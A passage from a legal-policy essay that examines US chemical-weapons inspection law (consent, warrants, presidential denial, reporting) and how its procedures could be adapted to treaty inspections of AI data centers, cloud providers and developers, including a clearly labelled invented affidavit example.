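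Congress wanted the people responsible to bear the cost. If the United States has to pay because of an inspector's conduct, the Act requires sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the disclosure. The sanctions include blocking their assets and barring them from US bank loans. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the disclosure faces at least five years of sanctions, although the president can waive those on national security grounds.

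An administration might hesitate to use such severe measures against a friendly country. The measures also depend on proving who leaked the secret, which is usually the hardest part of an industrial espionage case. Most owners will benefit more from covering the equipment before the inspectors see it than from a right to sue later.

### The president's power to deny a chemical inspection

Under section 307 of the 1998 Act (22 U.S.C. § 6727), the president can also deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The word "may" sets a low threshold. The section covers both routine and challenge inspections, and it does not require the president to consult a judge or the owner.

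The provision's opening words, "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", limit the president only weakly. They would make it harder to justify hiding a weapons program, but a president could fully accept the objective and still decide that a visit to a particular laboratory was too risky.

Denying an inspection can be both legal in the United States and a breach of the convention. American courts apply a later statute when it conflicts with an earlier treaty, so a US judge would probably uphold the denial, but other countries have no reason to accept an American statute as an excuse. The convention's concession on challenge inspections covers constitutional rules about property and searches, not a president's judgment about security. The convention protects secrets mainly through managed access, and hiding one machine is much easier to defend than turning away the whole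 inspection team.

Some places may well be so sensitive that even a carefully managed visit would reveal too much and no president would let inspectors in, whatever the statute provided. Supporters of section 307 could use this argument to defend it, but if they are right, the section mostly gives advance notice of a breach that the United States might otherwise have committed only in an emergency and, as Biden warned, encourages other governments to do the same. The nuclear treaty avoids this problem because it contains a national security exclusion.

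The government can also bar an individual inspector, for example over links to a foreign intelligence service, without stopping the inspection. The president must tell Congress each year how many inspectors the government has barred.

A company doing secret defense work can ask for a denial of an inspection but has no right to one. If the president denies the inspection, the company cannot face a penalty for keeping inspectors out.

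### Whether federal contractors can refuse

The day before the Senate voted on the convention in 1997, the Heritage Foundation warned that companies with government contracts "would not have the right to object and could be subjected to warrantless searches". It presumed that many of the companies inspectors wanted to visit would be contractors. The foundation did not explain why contractors would lose the right to object, but the fear was reasonable enough, because an agency can put many conditions in a contract and might have required contractors to admit inspectors.

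That prediction proved wrong for privately owned plants because section 102 of the 1998 Act (22 U.S.C. § 6712) bans forced waivers. Section 308 put a similar ban into federal procurement law. That ban mistakenly refers to an Act of 1997, but the error should matter little because section 102 protects contractors anyway.

Section 308 still lets an agency require access to check that a contractor is performing its contract. A company that makes protective masks for the Army may have to let Army inspectors watch the production line, but it can still refuse OPCW inspectors. An agency that used a contract inspection to bring in OPCW inspectors would be evading the ban.

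Heritage was closer to the truth about companies that run government-owned plants, where the government can consent to the inspection as owner. Commerce's chemical rules exclude facilities that an agency owns or leases, even when a contractor operates them, if the agency has chosen to be excluded. During the 1999 rulemaking, a company asked about government property leased to private firms. The Bureau of Export Administration answered that its rules apply if the tenant can decide independently how to use the site. A chemical company renting an old Army building on those terms would receive the same request for consent as any other private business.

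The ban on waivers prohibits making a waiver a condition of a contract, but it doesn't directly address an official who quietly passes over a company because it refused an inspection the year before. The company could make a good argument that this amounts to the same thing, but proving the official's motive would be difficult.

### Inspections so far

OPCW inspectors first visited a US industrial site under these rules in May 2000, about five months after Commerce published them. They had carried out 67 industry inspections by February 2006 and 100 by late 2008, or roughly a dozen a year in both periods. If chemical companies had refused as often as the Portland householders Justice Clark described in 1967, BIS would have needed about two warrants a year.

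These totals are good evidence that the United States could run a steady inspection program under the 1998 Act. They don't show how often owners refused, because an inspection under a warrant counts the same as one with consent.

There are reasons to expect few refusals. An owner who refuses a routine inspection usually gains only a short delay and perhaps a narrower search, and the judge has little discretion to reject a proper application. The company also has to deal with BIS again over its next declaration. But an owner who genuinely disputes the facts, or badly wants to protect one building, might prefer a precise warrant to open-ended consent. A low refusal rate would not show whether owners agreed freely or thought refusing was pointless.

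The reporting rules make it difficult for outsiders to check how often owners have refused. The 1998 Act requires the president to send Congress an annual report, in classified and unclassified form, on the number, cost and circumstances of inspections. Congress specifically asked about disrupted or delayed inspections abroad, but not about those in the United States. A domestic refusal could appear under "circumstances", but the Act doesn't require a count of refusals, warrant applications or presidential denials.

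Court records would give an incomplete count of refusals. If an owner refused, BIS got a warrant and the owner then let the inspectors in, there might be no published decision. A penalty case would be easier to trace, because State has to make the final decision public even though the hearing is normally closed. A lack of published cases would therefore be better evidence that owners obey warrants than that they always consent.

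The public can learn even less about nuclear visits. The chemical statute exempts confidential business information from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The U.S. Code provisions for the Additional Protocol exempt everything the government receives under the statute or the protocol, which would include the details of an IAEA visit even if they were not commercially sensitive. Officials can still publish totals, but an outsider has no right to see the file on how a particular owner responded.

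Commerce requires each inspected chemical company to report its total inspection costs within 90 days. Companies had asked for 180 days and for permission to give ranges or omit the figures. Commerce refused because Congress wanted the total every year, but it let each company choose how to calculate its costs. One company might count only lawyers' fees and overtime while another adds lost production, so a large difference between their figures could reflect their accounting more than the inspections.

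Under the Act, the Defense Department can help a private plant prepare for an inspection and normally charges the owner. The State Department pays instead for small businesses and for some larger producers that handle only the less dangerous chemicals.

The annual report must name any company that claims to have lost a trade secret and describe what the government did about it. This is more informative than a count of lawsuits, because a company may complain without being ready to wait out the year-long notice period and then sue. But the report covers only losses that companies have noticed, and a competitor that learned something useful from an inspection would have every reason to hide the source.

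## Adapting the procedure to declared AI data centers and developers

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would send inspectors into AI data centers, which house the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of these data centers in the United States are private property. The government could promise other countries access to them, as it did with chemical plants in 1997, but it would still need the owner's consent or a judge's warrant to keep that promise.

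### What AI treaty proposals say about private sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to build AI far smarter than people. The treaty would ban any training run (the computation that creates or improves a model) that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Some leading models had already passed that limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared and opened to monitoring. Companies could keep ownership of their data centers.

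Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 Act and the Commerce Department's rules as a precedent for a country restricting its own industry to meet a treaty commitment. The comparison is fair, but the Act also lets owners refuse inspectors and sets out what the government must do next. The draft agreement's articles on declared chips, on-site monitoring and challenge inspections mention neither the owner's consent nor a warrant. Countries would have to pass any laws they need to punish banned research, and the draft notes that the Fifth Amendment would require the US government to pay for any chips it seized.

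Other proposals also tend to treat access as something a country grants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections of data centers and AI developers among the methods that need the suspected nation's approval. In the United States, that approval would be only the first step. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, modeled on the OPCW and IAEA, that could halt large training runs, but the legal tools it lists are export controls, production limits and licenses.

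Two proposals focus on what inspectors could detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors install their own cameras inside data centers. An owner could object to either measure, and an engineer's finding that it works would not help the government in court.

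In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing an implementing statute at the same time would be sensible.

### Whether inspectors can enter AI companies now

No federal or state statute appears to give officials a specific right to enter an AI company's premises to check how it trains or runs its models. Officials can still enter for other purposes under general laws. For example, an OSHA inspector can visit a data center because people work there, but needs a warrant if the company refuses. The inspector cannot use that visit to count chips for a treaty body.

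An agency could not fill this gap by itself because, as *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict dangerous AI research, emphasizes, its authority must come from Congress. A contributor to the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that a president relying on existing statutes would probably have to use emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, because no existing statute explicitly mentions training runs for the most advanced models. The contributor thought the emergency powers were a poor choice after *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held by six to three that they did not authorize peacetime tariffs.

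The Defense Production Act looks more promising, because it lets the president inspect "premises or property" where necessary to administer the Act. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report very large training runs, though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But the Act is mainly about supplying national defense. It has no procedure for admitting foreign inspectors and no standards for a judge to use in deciding whether to issue a warrant for a treaty inspection if an owner refused entry.

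The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) names three state laws on advanced AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The California and New York laws rely mainly on safety plans and incident reports. None of the three appears to let an official enter a data center over the owner's objection.

Proposed federal laws focus more on testing models than on entering buildings. A bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require developers of the most powerful models to use licensed private verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the bill. The verifiers would report to the Commerce Department's AI testing center at least twice a year, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a dangerous release. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their own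 proposals. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one.

AI companies admit some outsiders voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. If a signatory refused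 its auditor access, officials could not use the accord as a legal basis for seeking a warrant.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already admitted some voluntarily, so their access currently depends on its consent. If Congress required companies to admit them and they acted for the government, their access would raise the same Fourth Amendment questions as a treaty inspection. Employee-like access would also be hard to describe in a warrant, which must list what inspectors may see.

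### Why reporting has to come first

A government needs a list of data centers before it can choose fairly which ones to inspect. Without declarations, BIS could not prove to a judge that a site was subject to routine inspection, and inspectors would have no reported information to verify.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed much the same order. Companies would first notify the government about large data centers and training runs. Auditors would then receive regular usage reports. Inspectors would visit only later, to check whether the reports were accurate and whether anyone had tampered with the chips.

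The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require each country to submit a register of its covered chips within 120 days after the treaty takes effect and to update it every 90 days. For each group of chips, the register would give their location, number and type, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers.

The United States would struggle to meet that deadline if it started from nothing. The first OPCW inspection of a US industrial site came about 19 months after the 1998 Act. Congress would do better to follow the nuclear statute and pass the law before the treaty takes effect. It could start the reporting duty earlier still, under domestic law, so that Commerce could find errors in the register before foreign inspectors did.

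The reporting duty should still apply when an owner refuses entry, as it does under the chemical statute. Otherwise the government would have little evidence for its warrant application.

### The chemical statute rewritten for AI

The affidavit would again make its first showing, that an agreement is in force, in one sentence. The White House accord would not qualify, because no other country is a party to it. The hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has agreed to establish with China would not qualify either.

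The second showing needs a threshold that a judge can check. Congress could base it on computing power or on what a company's models can do. Capabilities are a more direct measure of the danger, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A dispute over whether a model could help someone build a weapon would also need expert witnesses, whereas a judge could quickly compare a chip count with a threshold.

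The chemical rules set a higher threshold for inspection than for reporting, which spares small producers from inspection. The table applies the same idea to AI. It uses the draft treaty's somewhat optimistic assumptions about chip performance to show how long a site would need to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Computing power, in H100s | Time to complete a banned training run |
|---|---|
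| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 40,000 | 7 hours |

If inspections started at 1,000 chips, universities and smaller companies would mostly be exempt, but a site just below the threshold could break the ban in under two weeks. A threshold of 100 seems a better compromise. Negotiators would have to write the threshold into the treaty, because the United States would be in breach if its statute exempted sites that the treaty opened to inspection.

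Any threshold based on computing power will become outdated as developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered, for up to 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk. Congress should not let such a change bind American owners automatically. Commerce could adopt it by regulation, so owners would know about a new duty before facing a penalty for ignoring it.

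The statute should set different purposes for inspections of data centers and inspections of developers. At a data center, inspectors would check that the chips match the register and that the work done on them matches what the company declared. At a developer's offices, they would check that the company's records of its training runs match its reports. They could not use either inspection to look for copyright violations or unpaid taxes.

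Congress could combine two ways of selecting sites from the chemical statute. Inspectors could visit the largest data centers on a fixed schedule, just as every Schedule 1 facility is open to inspection. They could choose the rest by lottery, with a site's chance of selection depending on its computing power. Unlike the chemical lottery, this one should ignore any other information the inspectorate has about a site, so that suspicion of a company could not affect the odds.

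Neutral selection would matter even more here than for chemicals, because the draft treaty's governing council initially has only two members, the United States and China. An American company might reasonably suspect that its main foreign rival had arranged the visit. The two governments could each contribute a secret number to the lottery and reveal both afterward, so neither could control the result. A US official could then swear to the method from personal knowledge, which BIS cannot do when the OPCW makes its selection in The Hague.

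The annual cap on inspections should match the reporting schedule. If companies update the register every 90 days, four inspections a year would allow one for each update. The treaty would also need a national cap. The statute should specify which inspections count toward each cap and explicitly cover initial inspections, because the 1998 Act is unclear on both points.

### What inspectors could see

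The list of areas and records would need the most rewriting. Inspectors at a chemical plant compare what went in with what came out, and a data center has a rough equivalent in chip-hours, with one chip running for one hour as the unit:

chip-hours available = chip-hours on declared work + idle time + repair time

Inspectors would therefore want to see the computer halls, the network rooms, the spare chips and the power meters. They would also need purchase and transfer records, and the scheduler logs that show which jobs ran on each chip and when.

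Congress should protect model weights and users' conversations more firmly than it protected business data in 1998, when it excluded that data from inspections but let inspectors see it whenever the convention required. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are usually the most valuable item in an AI data center, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. An outright ban on copying weights or conversations would be safer than an exception that depends on how someone reads the treaty.

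The draft treaty already bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility, but it puts far fewer limits on what they may read. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to report all the code and training data, though inspectors might review them on site under supervision. A judge might hesitate to put "all training data" in a routine warrant. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court required warrants to be particularly exact when they cover material that the First Amendment may protect, and Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, though not its weights.

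Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even if it happens within the United States. The statute would have to authorize the disclosures required for an inspection, or a company that obeyed a warrant might break the export rules.

The template fits AI developers less well than data centers. Wasil and colleagues describe developer inspections that rely on interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly reviews of code. Since the chemical statute's warrants do not cover interviews, an engineer could refuse to answer questions even when inspectors had a warrant to search the office. Congress could leave interviews voluntary or create a separate power to take testimony, with a chance to object before a judge. A law that kept interviews voluntary would be easier to pass and might be enough at first, because inspectors could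 compare the developer's written records with the data center's logs.

### A worked affidavit for an invented data center

Pellworth Compute, the treaty and the statute in this example are all invented. Pellworth owns a data center in Iowa with chips equivalent to 40,000 H100s, which it uses only for its own models. The statute allows four inspections per site and 60 nationwide each year. It requires 72 hours' notice for each inspection and limits each one to 48 hours.

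At 9 a.m. on Monday, May 13, 2030, the international inspectorate notifies the US government that a team will arrive at 9 a.m. on Thursday. Pellworth receives BIS's request for consent at 11 a.m. and refuses at 3 p.m., which leaves BIS 66 hours to get a warrant.

| Showing | What BIS swears | Support |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Treaty | The agreement has been in force for the United States since January 1, 2029 | Public record |
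| (B) Site | Pellworth has more than 16 H100-equivalents, so it must report, and more than 100, so it is subject to routine inspection | Pellworth's register of April 1, 2030: 40,000 |
| (C) Purpose | To verify that the chips and their use match Pellworth's declarations | The statute's wording for data centers |
| (D) Search | Computer halls, network rooms, spare-parts store and power meters; chip purchase and transfer records, and scheduler logs, from January 1 to March 31, 2030. Inspectors will not view or copy model weights or users' conversations | Site plan and the statute's list |
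| (E) Caps | This would be Pellworth's second inspection of 2030 and the country's 19th, counting initial and routine inspections | BIS's inspection log |
| (F) Selection | The two governments drew the site by lottery, weighted only by computing power | Both governments' numbers and the published method |
| (G) Dates | Start no earlier than 9 a.m. on May 16; finish no later than 5 p.m. on May 18 | Inspectorate's notice |
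| (H) Duration | No more than 48 hours | The treaty's limit |

If the judge asks why inspectors need three months of logs when they can count the chips, BIS could answer that a count shows how much computing power Pellworth has but not how the company used it. Over 90 days, 40,000 chips provide 86.4 million chip-hours. On the draft treaty's assumptions, a banned training run needs about 280,000 chip-hours, or a third of 1 percent of that total.

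That answer should justify access to the logs. They are the right evidence to inspect, but they would not be conclusive. Chips sit idle and break down, and a log could easily be wrong by more than a third of 1 percent. A gap of that size would not show that Pellworth had broken the ban, and a balance with no gap would prove compliance only if no one had falsified the logs. Inspectors could compare the logs with the power records, although these too might miss a job lasting seven hours.

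A small change in the facts could defeat this application too. It would fail on showing (B) if Pellworth's register listed 90 H100-equivalents, and on showing (F) if the inspectorate had skipped the lottery and picked Pellworth because of a newspaper story about secret training.

### If a court treated AI as closely regulated

After several years of licenses, reports and audits, a court might decide that AI is dangerous enough to the public to count as a closely regulated industry, which would allow some inspections without a warrant. Congress would still have good reasons to keep the consent and warrant procedure.

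One reason to use the same procedure for every owner of AI chips is that many of them aren't AI companies. A threshold of 16 H100s could cover a hospital, a bank or a university laboratory, and owning a few racks of chips does not put a bank in the AI business. A court could accept warrantless inspections of a leading AI developer but reject them at the bank. With a single procedure, BIS would not have to guess which owners a court would let it inspect without a warrant.

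The procedure also lets an owner dispute the facts before inspectors enter, for example by sending BIS the receipt for a sale that took the site below the threshold. If the law gave no right to refuse, the owner might have to choose between accepting a penalty and letting foreign inspectors see its equipment.

The government would give up little in return, because even a warrantless program would need most of the same rules to satisfy the *Burger* test.

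The procedure would be harder to combine with some proposals for enforcing AI rules. Belfield suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. If that meant agreeing in advance to every inspection, the right to refuse would do little for a company that needs chips to stay in business. The 1998 Act bans the government from demanding such agreement in exchange for a contract or benefit, and Congress would have to decide whether to extend the ban to permission to buy chips. It could reasonably let the government require accurate reports as a condition of that permission while leaving consent to entry voluntary.

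### Whether the template is worth borrowing

The strongest reason to borrow the chemical statute's procedure is that it has worked, at least for routine visits. The bureau that escorts the inspectors now also controls exports of AI chips, and Congress has enacted the basic design twice. If an AI agreement came to the Senate as a treaty, some senators whose votes it needed would probably ask for warrants, as their predecessors did in 1997. Offering the procedure at the start might avoid another ten-year argument. An AI statute could also fix the drafting errors that Congress left in the original.

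Occasional visits may be too weak for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A data center could delete a log in seconds, whereas a chemical plant would find it hard to replace its reactors during three days' notice. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep tamper-evident logs at all times, so the evidence would exist before anyone announced a visit. But visits could still miss a short training run, which is why the draft treaty calls for permanent on-site verification.

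The penalties are also too small. Pellworth's chips would have cost about $1.25 billion at 2025 prices, so the chemical statute's fine of up to $48,119 a day might not deter its owners. A court order backed by contempt fines would be a more serious threat, but Congress should also set penalties in proportion to the size of the data center.

Companies would make the opposite complaint, that the template is too burdensome. The reporting threshold would cover many owners who have never trained a large model, and the largest companies would have to show their most valuable equipment to inspectors from rival countries. The United States has already rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The current administration also seems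 unlikely to pursue an inspection system on its own initiative, since Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

Most of this burden comes from the treaty, and a warrant requirement reduces it slightly by limiting what inspectors may see. But the compensation scheme could make copying the 1998 Act very expensive. The loss from a leaked chemical process might be in the millions of dollars, while a developer whose leading model appeared abroad after an inspection could claim billions. Once the developer had made an initial case, the government would have to show that an inspector did not leak the model, even though a hacker or an employee might just as easily have done so. Congress could cap the payments, but a company would be less willing to consent if the cap fell far below its model's value.

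## Undeclared AI sites, cloud customers and continuous monitoring

The affidavit for Pellworth Compute was fairly easy to write because Pellworth had registered its chips and used them only for its own models. Some owners would not register, and a cloud data center runs many customers' work at once, so affidavits for those sites would be harder to write. Even at a cooperative site, inspectors might need research records that the chemical and nuclear statutes normally exclude, and they would learn little about the rest of the year from a two-day visit.

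### Probable cause for a hidden data center

A hidden cluster of chips is not on the register, so a lottery cannot select it for inspection. If the owner refused an inspection, the chemical statute's rule for challenge inspections would require the government to get a criminal search warrant, for which it would need evidence of a crime. No federal law appears to make it a crime to own a large cluster without telling anyone, or to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Congress would have to create the offense before a judge could issue the warrant.

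A banned training run is the obvious offense, but evidence from outside a building rarely shows what the chips inside are computing. Suppose the owner of a Nebraska warehouse describes it as cold storage, but a distributor's records show that 1,000 H100s went there, the utility reports a steady load of about a megawatt, and a former technician describes racks of servers. A judge would likely find probable cause to believe that the warehouse holds an undeclared cluster. But the owner might be using the chips to run an old model for paying customers, which the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would allow at a monitored site.

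Congress would therefore need to make it a second offense to knowingly operate a cluster above the treaty's limit without registering it. It could model this on the chemical statute, which requires probable cause of "a violation of this chapter" for a challenge inspection warrant. In the U.S. Code, that chapter includes both the reporting rules and the inspection rules.

The drawback is that a paperwork failure becomes grounds for a criminal search. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16, and a university laboratory could easily own them without knowing the rule. Requiring knowledge of the rule would protect the laboratory but give the government more to prove. Congress could also phase in criminal liability, starting with clusters of more than 1,000 chips and extending it to smaller ones later. The draft requires registration within 120 days, but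 its plan for finding clusters allows two years for those of 16 to 100 chips.

Congress could avoid the criminal standard by adapting the nuclear statute, which allows an administrative warrant on "specific evidence" that a required report is incorrect or incomplete, to cover reports that an owner never filed. This would be easier for the government, but it is risky if hiding a cluster is also a crime. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that fire investigators who want further access to gather evidence for an arson prosecution need an ordinary criminal warrant. Senators who insisted on criminal warrants for suspected chemical sites would probably also object.

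### Turning intelligence into evidence

Large clusters are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no real use at 100. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100 of them need only 70 kilowatts, an amount many ordinary businesses use. For clusters that small, the government would depend more on sales records, undercover purchases and informants.

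Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. Its legality depends partly on the building. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court's approval of aerial photography of a Dow chemical plant suggests that a warehouse has less protection than a home. But three servers would fit in a garage, and the FBI would need a warrant to scan a garage attached to a house.

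High power use on its own is weak evidence of a crime. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data center. No judge could issue criminal warrants for all the smelters, since almost all of them are legitimate. Congress could instead authorize administrative warrants for every unregistered site above a fixed level of power use. That would meet the *Barlow's* requirement for neutral criteria, but it would also send AI inspectors into steelworks and cold stores that have nothing to do with AI.

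The best evidence would often come from an insider, who could tell a judge how they know what is in the building. The draft treaty would protect such informants from retaliation and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting violations.

Foreign intelligence is harder to use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty body adopt the "third party rule" of intelligence agencies, under which a government that receives a secret may not pass it on without the originator's permission. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the Justice Department from showing a judge the evidence that prompted the inspection. The treaty should require any country that requests an inspection to let a judge in the inspected country see its evidence in secret. American judges already read classified applications for foreign intelligence surveillance. Countries would offer fewer tips under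 this requirement, because some agencies would rather protect a source than see an inspection go ahead. If a prosecution followed, the defendant might also demand to know the source, and the government might have to drop the case to protect it.

Unlike the chemical treaty, the draft treaty requires its Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. This helps the United States, which would be a member and could withhold its vote until the Justice Department had a warrant application ready. But China could also delay its vote, or veto any inspection of its own sites.

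Once the Council agrees, the inspected country has only 24 hours to grant access. If the owner takes four hours to refuse, the government has 20 left to get a warrant. Article X of the draft makes no exception for constitutional limits on searches, so the United States would be in breach if a judge rejected the application. Negotiators should copy the clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention that takes such limits into account. They should also apply it to the part of Article X that lets officials inspect anyone who leaves the site during the 24 hours. Under American law, being near a suspicious building is not enough to justify searching a person, even though someone could carry a chip out in a backpack.

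### Who can consent in a cloud data center

Suppose Pellworth stops training models and leases its halls to a cloud provider. The provider installs its own chips and rents them to a developer, whose chatbot has a million users. The chemical statute accepts consent from the owner "or the operator, occupant, or agent in charge". That rule works when one company runs a plant. Read literally, it would let Pellworth consent to an inspection of a locked hall it has leased to the provider.

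The Supreme Court rejected that kind of consent in *Stoner v. California* (1964). A night clerk had let police into a hotel guest's room, where they found evidence linking the guest to a robbery. The Court held that the right to refuse belonged to the guest and that the clerk could not waive it. By taking a room, a guest accepts that maids and repairmen will come in, but not that the hotel may admit the police. A developer that rents chips likewise accepts that the provider's technicians will replace faulty ones, but it can argue that this does not allow the provider to admit inspectors.

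In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), a woman let police search the bedroom she shared with a suspect. The Supreme Court held that someone with "common authority" over a place can consent to a search of it, at least when the other occupant is absent. That authority comes from joint use and control, not ownership. A cloud provider that uses its scheduler every day can therefore consent to a search of the scheduler's logs. It has a much weaker claim to authority over a developer's encrypted files, which it stores but cannot read.

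Customer records raise a further difficulty. The Court had long held that people lose most of their Fourth Amendment protection for information they give a business, such as a bank. It limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after investigators obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. As NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains, *Carpenter* established that police conduct a search when they get days or months of such records from a phone company.

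In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court went further, holding that police conducted a search when they obtained the defendant's location data from Google, although the data covered only a few hours. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 meters at around the time of the crime. Justice Kagan compared location data to emails, photographs and documents, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026). That comparison suggests that a developer's code and a user's conversations are protected even on a cloud provider's computers.

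A log that shows only how many chips a job used, and for how long, is probably different. It looks more like an ordinary business record, and *Carpenter* left the older rule for bank records in place.

| What inspectors want | Who can probably consent |
|---|---|
| Corridors, cooling plant and power meters | Pellworth, as owner of the building |
| The leased halls and a count of the chips | The cloud provider |
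| Billing records and scheduler logs | The cloud provider |
| Code, training data and model weights | The developer |
| Users' conversations | Unclear; the developer can read them, but users may have rights of their own |

Congress could write this division into the statute, so that each party consents only for the space and records it controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has a similar rule for chemical plants that have changed hands. If the previous owner kept the old records, the current owner must tell BIS, which then requests them from the previous owner. A cloud provider could likewise have a duty to identify the customer that holds the records inspectors need. But the provider would dislike giving the government parts of its customer list, and BIS could hardly collect answers from hundreds of customers in four hours. BIS would do better to apply for a warrant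 for customers' files from the start.

Such a warrant could resemble the one in *Chatrie*, because it would cover many customers whom nobody suspects. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* points out that the Court did not decide whether the Virginia warrant was specific enough or supported by probable cause. But the police had used a method worth borrowing, in which Google first gave them anonymous data, then more data on a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three users.

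At a data center, the provider would first give inspectors an anonymous list of jobs showing how many chips each used, how long it ran and how much traffic passed between the chips. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could pick out the jobs that looked like large training runs. They would then get more detail on those jobs, and see names and code only for the few that still looked suspicious. In Virginia, the police did the narrowing themselves. Congress should require a judge's approval before inspectors see names and code.

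This would protect most customers, but a 48-hour inspection would barely leave time for it. A developer could also divide a banned run among several accounts so that no single job stood out. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that companies check the identity of anyone buying computing power, which would make dividing a run this way harder.

### When the research is the evidence

Both statutes keep inspectors away from research data unless the treaty requires access. This exclusion seldom hinders chemical inspectors, because a plant's output is stored in drums and listed in shipping records. An AI developer's output, by contrast, is a model, and the best evidence of how it was made is in code, training logs and records of experiments.

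The draft treaty would require reports on training runs above 10²² operations to cover all the code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would also both have to approve each run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about 17 minutes, so a large developer would need approval for many ordinary experiments.

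Copying the exclusion into an AI statute would therefore achieve little, because the words "unless required" would remove the protection for almost every run that mattered. Deleting those words would be worse, because US law would then forbid inspections that the United States had promised to allow.

A better approach would divide the records into three groups. Scheduler logs and operation counts would not qualify as research data, and inspectors could see them on any visit. Inspectors could read the code and training logs of a declared run, but only on site, on a computer with no network connection and with the company's staff present. Notebooks, plans and results unconnected to a declared run would be off limits unless the government had a criminal warrant. BIS's nuclear rules already make a similar distinction between declared and undeclared research data.

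The weakness is in the third group. Scher and colleagues worry about new methods that need far less computing power, which they note a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop. Such work would involve no declared run and might leave no trace outside the researchers' notebooks. The exclusion would protect honest companies' ideas, but it would also keep inspectors from seeing the records most likely to reveal this violation. Without the exclusion, though, inspectors from a rival country could read every unfinished idea in an American laboratory, and the Senate seems very unlikely to agree to that.

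The United States could propose that only American officials read the code at American companies and then certify the result to China. Companies would much prefer this. But China would ask for the same arrangement, and the United States would then have to trust Chinese officials' reports about Chinese developers.

Interviews are another way to learn about research without opening the files. The draft would allow American and Chinese officials to question people who have worked on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so this may be practical. But once Congress makes some research a crime, a researcher can refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. Companies have no such protection, so the government could still demand their records through a proper legal process. Congress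 could let officials promise not to use a researcher's answers against that person, but this would make some violations much harder to prosecute.

### Keeping digital evidence intact

An employee could rewrite a log in the four hours allowed for consent. On the draft treaty's figures, a company with 100,000 H100s could even complete a banned training run in under three hours.

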